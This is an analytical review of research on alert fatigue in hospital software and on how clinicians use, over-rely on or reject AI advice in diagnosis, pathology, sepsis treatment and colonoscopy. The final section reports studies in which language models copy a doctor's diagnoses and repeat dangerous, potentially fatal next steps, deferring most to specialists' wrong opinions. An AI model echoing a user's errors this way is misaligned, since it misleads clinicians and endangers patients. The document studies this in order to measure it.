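Alert fatigue is a decline in appropriate responses to alerts caused by exposure to too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones. It could arise in two ways. In overload, alerts arrive faster than clinicians can sort them, so they miss useful ones. In learned disregard, clinicians find that a certain alert is usually worthless and stop reading it, even on quiet days. A hospital should send fewer alerts at once if overload is the main cause, but if learned disregard is, cutting the total will do little unless the hospital removes the alerts that clinicians have learned to ignore.

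Ancker and colleagues tried to separate the mechanisms using records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who received nearly 1.6 million alerts between 2010 and mid-2013. About a quarter of the preventive-care and disease-management reminders and nearly a third of the drug warnings were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the same alert about the same patient that year.

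Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% lower rate. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year. This is evidence against the idea that clinicians ignore alerts simply because they are busy, although a yearly total is a crude measure of how busy a clinician is when an alert appears.

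If clinicians accept 40% of reminders when each visit brings one, a 30% fall with each additional reminder gives roughly the acceptance rate that Ancker and colleagues observed at three per visit.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Reminders accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 20% | 59 |
| 4 | 14% | 55 |
| 5 | 10% | 48 |

Beyond three reminders, each new one would lower the total number that clinicians accept, so adding one about smoking could do more harm, through missed vaccinations and blood tests, than good. This calculation assumes that extra reminders cause the fall in acceptance. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have differed in ways that the analysis did not adjust for.

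They treated repeated alerts as a form of overload, since clinicians must dismiss them to reach the useful ones. Repeated alerts fit the idea of learned disregard at least as well. Once a clinician had overridden a drug warning, repeating it for the same patient almost never changed the decision. The chance of another override was 99.9%, compared with 58.4% if the clinician had accepted the warning the first time. Some of this is consistency rather than fatigue, because a good reason for continuing a drug often still holds months later.

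Ancker and colleagues also tested whether acceptance of a new reminder peaks and then declines as people get used to it. Of six new reminders, only one, for flu vaccination, showed that pattern, probably because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six is a small sample, and an older experiment, *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), did find a decline. It followed 178 doctors who received alerts about patients suitable for a clinical trial. Their response rate fell by 2.7% per period but was still between 30% and 40% after 36 weeks.

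Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports a starting rate of about 50% that fell every two weeks. Ancker and colleagues describe the fall as weekly, but a weekly fall would have brought the rate down to about 19%, whereas a fall every two weeks gives 31%. The study involved 907 alerts, about five per doctor, which is very little repetition. Some doctors may simply have decided not to refer patients to this trial.

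The UCLA data allow a better test because they include both the other alerts in the same visit and all the reminders each doctor had seen in the previous 90 days. In Murad and colleagues' analysis of 55,649 visits, doctors who had seen more than 720 reminders had 62% lower odds of responding to the depression alert than those who had seen fewer than 125. From a response rate of 38%, that would be a fall to about 19%. Doctors who had seen between 125 and 333 reminders responded slightly more often than those who had seen the fewest. Competing alerts within the visit had a smaller effect. Three or more lowered the odds by 22%, and only among doctors who had seen a mid-range number of recent reminders.

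The timing also suggests that doctors learned to ignore the alerts. In June 2019 the average number of competing alerts per visit doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2. If doctors were only running out of attention within each visit, responses should have dropped at once, but they declined gradually over the following months. The decline began before a major software upgrade and the Covid-19 shutdown, so neither of those started it. However, Murad and colleagues counted reminders without judging whether they were useful, so their 90-day total doesn't separate the effect of volume from the effect of bad experience with earlier reminders. They also counted a response only when the doctor clicked something in the alert, so a doctor who discussed depression with the patient and then closed the chart was counted as ignoring the alert.

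Other evidence points to overload. Ancker and colleagues cite a chart review in which experts judged whether doctors were right to override warnings about warfarin, a blood thinner with many dangerous interactions. The only factor linked to wrong overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time. However, an influential review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. This is weaker evidence against overload than it seems, because where clinicians already override nearly every alert, the rate can hardly rise with more alerts.

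Both mechanisms probably operate. Learned disregard probably explains more of the slow decline, and overload more of the mistakes made when there are many warnings. The two largest datasets come from outpatient clinics, where a doctor deals with one patient at a time, but the Australian hospital doctors gave a similar account. They complained of repetition, irrelevance and several alerts arriving together, and seldom blamed the total number of alerts.

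### Measuring fatigue

Hospitals usually infer alert fatigue from the override rate, which counts sound clinical decisions as well as dismissals caused by fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews for a better measure (*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, 2026). Only one review defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

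Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained, statistically significant fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after adjusting for other influences on how clinicians respond. For example, suppose 60% of responses to a new alert were appropriate in its first two months and 40% were a year later. If staffing and the mix of patients had not changed, the estimate of fatigue would be 20 percentage points.

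The proposal usefully leaves justified overrides out of the count, but it is still a hypothesis that needs testing. It would also be expensive, because somebody has to review charts and decide which responses were appropriate. It needs a baseline from before fatigue set in, which no longer exists for drug warnings that doctors have been overriding for a decade. Even a junior doctor who arrives from another hospital may already have the habit of overriding them. Studies would also have to run for longer. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, found that nearly half of hospital evaluations had collected their data within six months of a system's introduction.

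The interviews with the 20 Australian junior doctors suggest that a single measure would miss part of the problem. The doctors said their fatigue varied in degree with the type of alert, the hour and the workload, and one said it came in waves. None described being wholly fatigued or wholly unaffected. After making a mistake, some paid attention again for a while, then slipped back.

Alert fatigue also took different forms. Sometimes doctors failed to see an alert at all. Sometimes they recognised it by its layout and closed it without reading it, which many considered efficient and did not find tiring. Alerts that they read carefully but struggled to interpret did tire them. Ray and colleagues' measure would record no fatigue in a doctor who struggled this way but responded correctly every time. A questionnaire would identify that doctor but miss one who is content to close every alert unread,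 who is arguably the greater danger to patients. Newton and colleagues recommend using clinicians' reports alongside the system's data.

### Retiring, ranking and rerouting alerts

The simplest remedy is to switch off alerts that nobody needs. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug-interaction warnings, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, so acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%. This doesn't show that pharmacists read the remaining warnings more carefully, because removing warnings they always overrode would raise the acceptance rate by itself. If they had been accepting seven of every 100 warnings and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would accept the same seven out of 50, which is 14%. Fewer interruptions are a benefit in themselves, but to show that the change also relieved fatigue, the hospital would need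 to find that pharmacists accepted more of the warnings it kept than they had before.

Hospitals could start by reducing repeat alerts like those in Ancker and colleagues' data. Once a clinician has overridden a warning about a patient, the system could stop showing that clinician the same warning for that patient unless something relevant changes, such as the dose or the patient's kidney function.

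Severity tiers rank alerts by danger, so that the most serious ones interrupt and the rest appear passively or in a milder form. Marilyn Paterno and others reported in 2009 that doctors complied more with drug-interaction alerts when the software tiered them. But when Hussain and colleagues compared studies, tiered pop-ups did not appear to be accepted more often than other pop-ups. They compared individual features by eye, and the few studies differed in many ways besides tiering, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Acceptance also doesn't measure the interruptions that tiering avoids, which may be its main benefit.

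Severity tiers work only if doctors trust them. At the Alabama hospital, doctors overrode 98.5% of allergy alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was not. The recorded severity had almost no influence on their decisions, and a red border marking the most serious alerts would have to overcome this habit of overriding nearly all of them.

Rerouting alerts looks more promising. In the 22 studies where Hussain and colleagues could compare later changes to orders, prescribers accepted 39% of advice from pop-ups and 62% of advice that reached them in other ways. Four of the seven systems that didn't use pop-ups sent the alert to a pharmacist, who then advised the prescriber on tasks such as adjusting doses for kidney disease and choosing antibiotics. Other routes included faxes, letters and a check that the prescriber started.

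The pharmacist's tact and the prescriber's respect for a colleague may explain some of the difference, but selection probably explains much of it. If a pharmacist sees ten alerts, discards seven, telephones the doctor about the other three and persuades the doctor twice, the acceptance rate is 67%. If all ten had gone straight to the doctor, the same two changes would have given a rate of 20%. Selection spares the doctor seven interruptions, but the pharmacist still has to read all ten alerts. Routing alerts to pharmacists therefore depends on having enough pharmacists, including at night, because a warning held until morning may come after the first dose.

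### Filters and what they can hide

A filter suppresses some alerts automatically, using either a fixed rule or a machine-learning model. Fixed rules can remove many of them. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, sensors produced a median of 74 alerts per patient per day. Removing faulty readings reduced this to 67, and ignoring deviations that were too small or too brief reduced it to five. These patients were at home, so the result may not hold on hospital wards. A filter based on duration also delays the alerts it lets through, because it has to wait to see whether a deviation lasts.

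Masud and colleagues estimated how many allergy alerts a rule could suppress at an Alabama hospital. The hospital's software produced 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, an average of 11 per patient who had any, and doctors overrode 98.9% of them. In 52% of all alerts, the patient had received the ordered drug after the allergy was recorded. They suggest that the hospital could potentially suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts safely, presuming these patients tolerate the drug.

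The upper figure seems too high because it includes the 18% of alerts in which the patient had received the drug only before staff recorded the allergy, and one of those earlier doses may have caused the reaction. Even the lower figure depends on the assumption that patients tolerated the drug, since a record that a nurse gave it does not show that the patient was well afterwards. The study was retrospective and nobody switched any alerts off, so it measured how many alerts a rule would remove but not how removing them would affect patients.

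Machine-learning filters can weigh more information, such as the severity of the old reaction and the exact drug. The largest reduction in alerts was at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, the machine-learning system MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts there than the hospital's older rules. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes.

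The last figure could be a total or a rate per alert. If it is a total, MedAware was better in every respect. A rate seems more likely, given how few alerts there were. In that case, MedAware produced a hundredth of the alerts, each with eight times the effect, so it would have led to about 8% as many changes overall. By the same arithmetic, it would have produced only about 5% as many relevant alerts. Some of the missing alerts may have been trivial, but a hospital should find out what they were before turning off its old system. The two systems also detect different problems. In a study at two Boston hospitals, the existing software would not have produced 68% of MedAware's alerts, and reviewers judged about 80% of a sample clinically valid. These results are a stronger reason to consider adding such a system than to replace the old one with it.

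A filter that learns from clinicians' past responses can hide useful alerts. At the Alabama hospital, a model that predicted an override every time would have been right 98.9% of the time, but it would have hidden all 1,074 alerts that doctors accepted. A better model would still learn to imitate the doctors, including any who close allergy alerts without reading them. Informal conversations at the hospital suggested that many do, and that they choose whatever override reason the software offers by default. If doctors wrongly dismiss warnings about a certain antibiotic, the filter will stop showing those warnings, even to a new doctor who would have read them.

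Some systems could go further and change the record itself. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* discusses software that suggests downgrading a recorded penicillin allergy after the patient has tolerated a related drug. This could remove a false label that has kept a patient from the best antibiotic for years. But if the inference is wrong, every later doctor and software system will rely on the error. Suppressing a single alert at least leaves the allergy visible to anyone who opens the list.

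Clinicians can't override or complain about alerts they never see, so a hospital will not learn about a filter's mistakes from ordinary use. It can log the alerts the filter suppresses and have a pharmacist check a random sample. With the Alabama hospital's volume and a filter that removed half the alerts, a 2% sample would be about three alerts a day, or 1,000 a year. If one suppressed alert in 1,000 concerned a real danger, the filter would hide about 50 of these a year and the pharmacist would find about one. The hospital would do better to check more of the alerts about life-threatening reactions and fewer about nausea.

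## What clinicians do with wrong or unwelcome advice

Acceptance rates for drug warnings measure how often clinicians follow the software's advice, but not whether they should. Patients benefit when clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and automation bias is one of its causes. Rejecting correct advice is called under-use.

### Four outcomes behind one average

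Suppose four doctors each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, with help from an AI that is right on 80 of them.

| Doctor | Accepts right advice | Rejects right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Rejects wrong advice | Correct answers | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
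| C | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

A doctor's overall accuracy doesn't show whether they rely on an AI too much or too little. Suppose four doctors answer the same 100 questions with advice from an AI that is right on 80 of them. Doctors A, B and C each get 80 right. A follows all the advice, including the 20 wrong answers. B accepts 10 wrong answers and rejects 10 correct ones. C rejects all 20 wrong answers, but also 20 correct ones. A course on the dangers of AI might help A but would probably make C worse. How often doctors agree with the AI is no better as a measure, since B and doctor D both agree with it 80 times, but D makes no errors.

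Both figures, together with how often the AI was right, are enough to calculate all four outcomes here, but only because each question has two possible answers. With more than two, a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis can still choose another wrong one. The table also doesn't show what each doctor would have answered alone. A doctor who accepts a wrong answer might have given it anyway, so measuring the influence of advice requires either an earlier unaided answer or a comparable group without the advice.

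### Wrong advice, whoever gives it

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial of wrong advice with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations. The other half had access to a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

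Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% when the advice for half the cases contained errors, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Participating physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the partly flawed advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors did not affect scores on the other half of the cases, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points on average.

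As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained physicians to compare with, and they might have done worse, so the result does not show that the training failed. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested another remedy.

In a reply to the first trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu made the more basic objection that any wrong information harms reasoning, whoever supplies it. A junior doctor who hears from a senior colleague that a patient's chest pain is muscular may stop thinking about a torn aorta. Qazi and colleagues measured automation bias as the gap in scores between their two groups, so their figure includes whatever harm the same errors would have done if they had come from a colleague.

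A third group of physicians could help distinguish between the two readings if they received the same recommendations, including the errors, attributed to a human expert. If their scores fell as much as with AI advice, the harm would come from wrong information in general, and if they fell less, the additional harm with AI advice would be specific to AI. A fourth group with no advice would show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than none.

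*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared how doctors respond to advice from an AI and from a human. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by a similar amount under either label. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but this made no difference to their diagnoses. Doctors' opinions of a system are therefore a poor way to predict how far they will rely on it.

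These results favour Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but they don't settle the matter for language models, because a few lines of written advice may persuade less than a fluent argument for a diagnosis. The label can also make a difference when the advice is right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later experiment with the same materials but only correct advice, doctors were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI.

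Gaube and colleagues also concluded that some doctors are especially susceptible to wrong advice, but each doctor saw only two X-rays with wrong advice, which is very few to judge a doctor by. Among those in internal and emergency medicine, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% got both right. If all of these doctors had the same 62% chance of error on each X-ray, about 38% would get both wrong and 14% both right, which is close to the actual results. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so some of the "susceptible" doctors may also have missed abnormalities they would have missed anyway.

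Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. Sánchez reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. The experiment shows that experts can be misled, but it did not measure how often this happens in a working clinic.

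The absence of a flag can also mislead clinicians. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British breast-screening readers looked at cases in which the AI had missed a cancer. Their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. A nurse could make the same mistake by taking the lack of a sepsis alert as a sign that the patient is safe.

### How much checking is worthwhile

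Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose that doctors decide how closely to check an AI's advice by considering how accurate it is compared with them and whether it makes different mistakes. In 100 yes-or-no cases, for example, the AI alone might be wrong 10 times and the doctor alone 30 times. If the AI's 10 errors all fall among the doctor's 30, the doctor cannot catch any of them by relying on their own judgement, because the AI is right whenever the two disagree.

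If the AI errs only where the doctor is right, they disagree in 40 cases, with the AI right in 30 and the doctor right in 10. Scrutiny could correct the AI's 10 errors, but it could also lead the doctor to reject up to 30 correct answers. It improves accuracy only if the doctor is more than three times as likely to reject the AI's answer when it is wrong as when it is right. General advice to "stay critical" doesn't achieve that, since it can lead the doctor to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The doctor needs something that helps tell them apart, such as a bedside finding that the AI did not have.

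The proposal seems right in principle but is hard to follow on a ward. A doctor sees one case at a time, often without learning the outcome, and cannot estimate either figure from memory. The hospital would have to measure doctors and software on the same cases, separately for each kind of problem.

### Anchoring and time pressure in pathology

Many clinical judgements are estimates, and a clinician can move part of the way towards a wrong number without adopting it. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to information seen early, such as an AI's estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied anchoring in 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round,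 half the images had a ten-second countdown.

The percentage of tumour cells matters because a common form of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25%. Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as right if it correctly placed the sample above or below that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, a participant who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. In 29, a participant who had been wrong alone followed it to a right answer.

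By that count, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, yet the average error in the estimated percentage fell from roughly 14 points to 12. Both can happen because an estimate can move closer to the true figure but cross the cutoff for a suitable sample. For example, a pathologist might first estimate 40% when the true figure is 26%, then change the estimate to 24% after seeing the AI's 20%. The error falls from 14 points to two, but the pathologist now wrongly calls the sample unsuitable.

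The 7% is hard to interpret as a measure of automation bias. Its denominator includes assessments where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among cases where the AI was wrong must be higher. But people often give different answers when they look at the same image twice, and some of the 38 would have changed from right to wrong without any AI. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many.

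To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted an equation in which the final estimate depends on both earlier ones:

final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

The participants therefore gave the AI's estimates nearly as much weight as their own. This is not necessarily a bias, since averaging two independent estimates is often the best way to use them. It becomes a bias when people keep giving weight to bad estimates, and these participants gave inaccurate AI estimates less weight but did not disregard them. The figure of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence, though. Even a second estimate made without the AI would tend to resemble the AI's, because both track the true percentage, and the equation would count that resemblance as the AI's influence.

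Under the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the participants' own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Participants switched from right to wrong 19 times out of 280 both with and without the countdown. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 points compared with 19, but the difference could easily be chance because there were so few cases and the errors varied so widely. A ten-second timer is also a crude imitation of the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

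More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, and average confidence was higher with the AI than without it. A pathologist's confidence in an assisted answer is therefore weak evidence that they reached it independently of the AI.

### Ignoring, negotiating, considering and relying

Researchers can only count under-use of advice where they know the advice was right. In the GPT-4 trial, doctors with access to the model scored well below the model alone, so they must have missed out on good answers. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure why, and clumsy prompts could explain the gap just as well as rejected suggestions could.

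Treatment decisions are harder still, because clinicians often don't agree on a right answer. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four sepsis patients from real records, with AI advice for three of the patients. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a model trained on past patients to learn which treatments were followed by survival. It sorts patients into 750 states and, for each four-hour period, recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The clinicians used it in four ways.

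| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision themselves, unaffected by the advice |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took up some parts, such as the drug, dose or timing, and changed or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted the whole recommendation when unsure, and otherwise rejected it |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

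One of the clinicians who negotiated with the advice did not really object to a small dose of vasopressor, but would give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids did not work. Another found the exact volume of fluid useful because it was "one less decision" to make. An experiment that let clinicians only accept or reject the advice would record the first response as a rejection and might miss the benefit to the second clinician. Some clinicians who ignored the advice said it had still made them doubt themselves, and this effect would not show up in a count of decisions.

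The agreement figures barely showed this. Clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI in 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, and in 33% when they did not. Most of the apparent acceptance was therefore agreement that would have happened anyway. Seeing the advice also seemed to move clinicians away from the treatment that most senior doctors chose unaided. Agreement with that choice fell from 63% to 50%. But clinicians mostly did not switch to the AI's choice. Of 36 decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice, only six fully matched the AI's. Each version of the display had only 24 decisions, and these differences were not statistically significant.

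It is also unknown how much of the rejection was under-use. Nobody had tested the AI Clinician prospectively on patients, and other researchers had criticised it for recommendations that departed from bedside practice. Eleven of the clinicians wanted information the system did not have, such as the results of an ultrasound scan or of raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. Waiting for such a test may be better care than either accepting or rejecting the advice.

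Building on these findings, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that most experiments treat reliance as a yes-or-no choice, show the advice at a moment when no real system would, and test only the AI's own task rather than the clinician's whole job. If a wrong diagnosis from the AI leads a doctor to order the right test, such an experiment counts it as harm, though the patient may benefit. Experiments can also miss uses that the designers did not plan, such as showing an AI's explanation to a colleague to justify a decision.

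The argument is a good reason to record more than the final answer, but clinicians who use part of the advice do not necessarily use it well. A clinician who takes the AI's vasopressor dose and her own fluid dose ends up with a combination that neither she nor the AI would have chosen, and nobody knows how such combinations affect patients. For problems with a checkable answer, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, the four outcomes remain the better measure. For treatment, researchers could record each component of the plan before and after the advice, along with any test that the advice prompted.

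### Skill without the software

Reliance on AI could also affect how clinicians work when it is off. Almost all the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious areas on the screen. A doctor's performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

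Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

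There was no sign that the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. They found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and six cancers in the first period and eight in the second, but these numbers are too small to rule out harm.

This before-and-after comparison could not adjust for everything that changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it, but the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The true increase was probably larger, because the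 study left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived.

Doctors in a hurry would spend less time inspecting the bowel as they withdraw the camera. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, that the study did not report how long these inspections took. The fall in detection was also larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, according to The Hospitalist. Chance alone tends to produce this pattern, since a centre with an unusually good three months will usually do less well in the next three, though Budzyń and colleagues found it surprising.

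Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate also fell in examinations with the AI switched on. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports a rate of 25.3%, down from 28.4% before the software was introduced. The AI may have weakened the doctors' own search and only partly made up for it. If so, suggests Yuichi Mori, the senior author, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made worse. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also lower detection rates with and without AI, without any loss of skill.

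A Norwegian follow-up published in June 2026, which Mori also worked on, found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

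| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the AI. After it was removed, their rate looked higher than at the start, but the gain almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three doctors who had started with below-average rates did only 56 of the 476 examinations in that last phase, which raised the group's rate. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage.

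The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors used to on-screen markers may search less actively on days without them, but resume active searching once the markers are gone for good. That would be a lapse in vigilance rather than a loss of skill, which would fit Osmani's doubt that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The lapse would still matter to patients examined on the days without AI.

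The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks, however. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The results are also statistically compatible with a fall in their detection rate from 28% to about 23%. The study counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it could have missed a decline in finding smaller ones. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced, but the doctors' growing experience over that time could have hidden a loss.

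Sánchez searched for studies up to August 2026 and found no direct evidence on loss of skill outside colonoscopy, so nobody knows whether years of deterioration alerts make nurses slower to notice a sick patient when the system is down. A convincing test would randomly assign wards or centres to work with or without AI and compare unaided performance in both groups over the same months.

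## Order of opinions, explanations and confidence cues

Designers have tried to help clinicians tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice by changing whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first, adding explanations, or showing how confident the AI is. Each feature depends on the clinician taking a particular mental step, such as comparing two independent opinions or looking for a flaw in an argument. Trials mostly measure whether decisions improve, which can happen even if the clinician never takes that step.

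### Who gives the first opinion

A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis first may consider a disease she would have missed, but she may also anchor on the AI's answer. If she answers first, she has her own opinion to compare with the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case, list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticise each diagnosis.

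One group of doctors read the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group first answered with conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted their answers into the AI and decided whether to revise them. Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The comparison score of 75% for conventional resources came from the second group's answers before they saw any AI output.

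The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most directly to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). But the researchers tested this difference with a method that treats every case as independent, although each doctor completed about four. A doctor who does well on one case tends to do well on the next, so the interval should probably be wider, which makes the advantage less certain.

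No group revised its answers without AI, so some of the AI-second group's improvement may have come from looking at the case twice. But the AI-first group had no second attempt and still scored about ten points above the comparison group, so the AI probably contributed most of the gain. After seeing the AI's analysis, doctors improved their score for diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases but lowered it in 8%.

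In the earlier GPT-4 trial, which used the same cases and scoring, doctors with ordinary access to the model did little better than those without it. Everett and colleagues credit their new workflow for the larger gain in their trial. That is plausible, because the workflow had every doctor paste in the whole case and read a structured analysis. However, 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI before, compared with 8% in the later one, so experience may account for part of the gain.

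The paper reports two scores for the AI working alone, 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract. The 87% is apparently the mean and the 90% a rounded median, since the discussion gives a median of 89.5%. The doctors' scores are means, so 87% is the fairer comparison. It is only two points higher than the score of the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first. Both figures come from just 30 AI responses, five for each case. They may also be slightly too low, because graders counted only the first three of the AI's seven suggested next steps, although nobody had told it to list the best ones first.

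### When the AI anchors on the doctor

In the AI-second group, the model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but that answer was already in its input. A language model generates text from everything in its input, and telling it to ignore one part does not remove that part's influence.

Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 29 analyses from each group. When the model had seen the doctor's three diagnoses, its own list included all three in 48% of cases. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, they compared the same doctors' lists with analyses the model had written without seeing them. All three matched in one of 29 cases (3%). For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

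The model listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat the doctor's three and still add two. The greater danger is that the doctor may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. If she suspects a clot in the lung and the AI lists one too, she may stop looking for other causes, even though the AI may only have copied her suggestion.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. When the input included a clinician's list that lacked the right diagnosis, the share of AI lists containing that diagnosis fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and zero for Gemini 3 Pro on a high reasoning setting. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested next steps that expert clinicians had rated as potentially fatal,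 and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

The apparent status of the person giving an opinion also affects how much it sways a model. In *ROUNDS* (2026), the same wrong diagnosis lowered the accuracy of all seven models more when it came from a clinician than when it came from a layperson. On one set of skin cases, average accuracy was 34% with the clinician's label and 61% with the layperson's. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 shifted most when the wrong answer came from a specialist in the field. Most opinions in a hospital record carry a clinician's name, so a model may defer most when a specialist has made the mistake.

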